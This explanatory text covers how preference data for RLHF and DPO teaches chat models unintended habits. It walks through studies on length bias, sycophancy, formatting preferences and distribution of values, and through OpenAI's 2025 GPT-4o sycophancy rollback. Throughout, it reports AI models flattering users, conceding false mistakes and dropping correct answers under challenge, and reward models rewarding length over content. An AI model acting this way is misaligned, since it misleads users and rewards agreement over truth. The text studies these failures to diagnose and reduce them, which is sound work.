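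Giving every language an equal share of the training mixture isn't necessarily best. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) had a model answer the same training question, such as a Japanese one about which city is home to Ferragamo's head office, in several languages during reinforcement learning. Mixtures dominated by English or by the question's own language both beat training in a single language on most benchmarks. Using all the languages equally brought no further improvement and sometimes did worse. The paper's method learns which languages to use instead of fixing the shares in advance.

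The best shares also depend on whom the model is for. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studies pretraining, expresses this as minimising

$$J(p) = \sum_j w_j\, L_j(p)$$

where $p$ is the set of language shares, $L_j$ is the model's loss on language $j$ and $w_j$ is that language's importance, such as its share of users. At the best mixture that includes every language, a small increase in any one language's share would reduce the weighted loss by the same amount. If Hindi would bring a larger reduction than English, the developer should shift some of the data from English to Hindi. The same reasoning could apply to preference data, but a developer would first have to measure how comparisons in one language affect answers in another.

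## Which unintended habits do preference datasets teach?

Preference datasets can teach a chat model to write longer answers, agree with its users, hide its uncertainty and add headings, even if nobody meant to reward these habits. A habit can start whenever a feature appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The reward model learns to score that feature highly, and the policy then produces more of it.

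### How a 60% preference becomes a habit

Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A reward model that learns this pattern will give a response about 0.41 points just for being the longer one. If a short answer deserves 0.3 points more for its content, the longer answer will still score higher.

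Training then amplifies the preference. Suppose the policy starts by writing the long version of an answer half of the time. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the long version by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58, so the policy would write the long version 98% of the time. Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches this optimum, but a moderate preference among annotators can still become a very strong habit in the model.

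Some of the 60% may be justified, since longer answers often contain more information. But the reward model can learn to tell useful detail from padding only if the dataset has enough comparisons in which a padded answer loses.

### How much of RLHF's gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF comes from longer responses. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and the WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD datasets. RLCD contains synthetic pairs made by prompting a model for better and worse replies. They sorted responses from before and after RLHF into groups of similar length and compared reward scores within each group, where any gain had to come from something other than length.

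| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Score advantage this implies | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

(The score advantages are calculated from the win rates.)

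On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% figure is uncertain because the answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. But with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers much shorter, the share from other changes was still only 15%. On StackExchange, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by making them longer.

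The dataset with the weakest preference for length produced the strongest dependence on it. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models made low-confidence predictions on most of the training comparisons. The high-confidence predictions mostly favoured the longer response, whether or not people had chosen it. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may rely on it when the other reasons for people's choices are too hard to learn.

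The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on StackExchange and 64% on RLCD. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The AI judges in these comparisons may favour long answers too, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer answers than the length formula did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from reaching the target by repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive.

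One remedy for length bias is to remove comparisons until longer and shorter responses win equally often. This worked well on StackExchange, where the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still scored longer responses higher, and the policy got worse. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

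*Olmo 3* instead limited the difference in length between the two responses in each preference pair, which lowered benchmark scores right after DPO but led to a better final model.

### Do people prefer flattery?

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

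To see whether preference data encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the score advantage from having more of that feature when everything else is the same. This formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

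A single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, equivalent to a score advantage of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred, so the data rewards both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when truth and agreement with the user conflict. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then used the reward model for Claude 2 to score a correction and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The agreeing response scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of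 the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also became less reliable at choosing the truth as the misconceptions got harder.

Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made some kinds of sycophancy less common. But during reinforcement learning against it, the chat model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's errors. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't have caused all of it.

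### Agreement isn't always flattery

A model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. They compared three datasets:

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable |
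|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak. Much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as in response to correct factual claims. They conclude that annotators don't simply like flattery.

But the preference looks stronger when ties are excluded. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, nearly the same rate as in the length example above. A reward model could learn this as a general rule. The researchers warn that a dataset full of valid claims could favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing is rewarded.

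The datasets also differed in whether people preferred agreement when users were wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors were judging replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a project on values. This may not fully explain the gap, because the responses also differed between datasets.

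AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played these values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

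*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models after each training stage and found that much of their sycophancy was already there after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The preference stage often made little or no difference on most of the paper's benchmarks. This may be true of many models, but the tests on *Olmo 3* described below show that it isn't true of all of them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

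In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI reported these facts:

- The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began to reverse it on 28 April.
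- The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to how the model used memory and newer data.
- Most of OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

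OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably made the shift worse, since they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report the result of training the same update without the ratings, which would have tested their effect much more directly.

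A made-up example shows how the explanation could work. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 points lower on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.14 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and both signals stay the same, flattery raises the combined score by 0.02 points, and training will start to encourage it.

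A thumbs-up is also a judgement of one reply at one moment. In its first post on the rollback, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An annotator who judges only the next reply has the same limitation.

### Preferences the data can't measure

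OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Preference data could help developers learn how people differ, but only if the responses people choose between differ in the same ways. If someone who is grieving would like a reply that mentions their faith and neither response does, their choice doesn't reveal this preference, and the model keeps whatever tendency it had before.

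To measure the size of this problem, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose between four responses to everyday requests such as travel advice. In most sets, the responses varied along one of two scales, either from traditional and religious values to secular ones or from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

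People's values differed widely within every country, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts gave similar answers, at least in English. The models' answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and their range of values covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out cases where participants preferred an ordinary response from a Llama model, which may make the mismatch look larger than it is.

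Asking a model for more responses is an inefficient way to get a wider range of values. In sets of four ordinary responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. If every response had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance would be about 4%, and it would take 23 responses to reach 60%. The researchers reached 60% with four by asking for all four at once and telling the model that the responses should represent diverse values. The same instruction raised the figure for security-focused values from 30% to 53%.

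This also affected training. The researchers tried to teach models each set of values using prompts from PRISM, a 2024 dataset with a demographically balanced group of annotators. Prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all worked poorly with PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models. All four methods worked much better with responses from a single model prompted to give varied answers. Meta used this approach to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment.

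### Finding habits automatically

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could only find habits they had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself. It works in three steps:

1. Turn both responses in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 features.
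2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and have it describe the feature in words. Another model checks the description on pairs the first one hasn't seen.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and code. These are some of the features they found:

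| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | States a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
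| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit (Stanford SHP) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These are correlations, and their causes may not be obvious. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they probably don't dislike sustainability. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with the subject. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about solar panels.

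The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF creates a similar risk. Annotators may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn never to admit doubt. The preference for direct advice also fits the earlier finding that judging one reply at a time can discourage clarifying questions.

Some preferences conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but count against it in HH-RLHF. Combining these sources may cancel out a preference or let the largest dataset determine it.

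The method also helps explain why training on Arena votes lowered safety scores when Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets. Voters' dislike of refusals is probably only part of the reason, because they still preferred sexual content after Movva and colleagues removed every pair with a refusal.

An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. In Community Alignment, annotators chose bullet points over paragraphs far more often overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the average would give these people the wrong format nearly every time.

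The features only partly explain people's choices. They scored an average of 0.672 at predicting them, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Does editing the data remove the habit?

Changing a few labels can correct a habit if developers can identify the comparisons that teach it. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data, and its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed about the same.

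Chance on this four-option test is 25%. The original reward model scored far below that, and the edited one was still wrong more than half the time. Movva and colleagues didn't train a chat model with the edited reward model, so the effect on actual refusals is unknown. Relabelling could also increase false refusals if some of the original refusals were unnecessary.

Editing failed in a case where the habit was spread across the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* with 1,000 factual questions that it had answered correctly. A user then challenged each answer, for instance by saying it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

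The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn, and 11 examples had a user correcting a fact. Chosen responses agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones did. When only one of the two responses accepted a user's false claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

The habit seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses. About half of the data consists of the strong-weak pairs described earlier, in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains the policy towards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, which can apparently include behaviour that never appears in the data.

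Three further tests support this explanation:

- Training only on the pairs from these two models raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%.
- Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.
- Tülu 3's official model became slightly less sycophantic after DPO on pairs labelled by an AI judge. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled instead.

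The Tülu result also suggests why *Don't Blame The Preferences* found little effect from preference training in other models. The effect on sycophancy depends on which models wrote the responses, and the tests measured different behaviours.

Blank and colleagues then tried to remove the sycophancy by filtering the training data. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, looked for training pairs that shifted activations in the same direction, and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, but sycophancy didn't fall. The method can work, since they report that it had previously removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour after filtering out 30,000 pairs.

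In random samples, about 75,000 pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. This helps to explain the failure, because a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset and still have the problem. Reversing the labels does remove the problem, but it also trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

A more practical solution is to change which models write the responses. Training only on the judge-labelled half of the *Olmo 3* data, where responses came from 23 models, raised sycophancy less than half as much. Blank and colleagues recommend pairing responses from similarly sycophantic models, or drawing responses from a large pool of models so that no single model's habits dominate the chosen ones.
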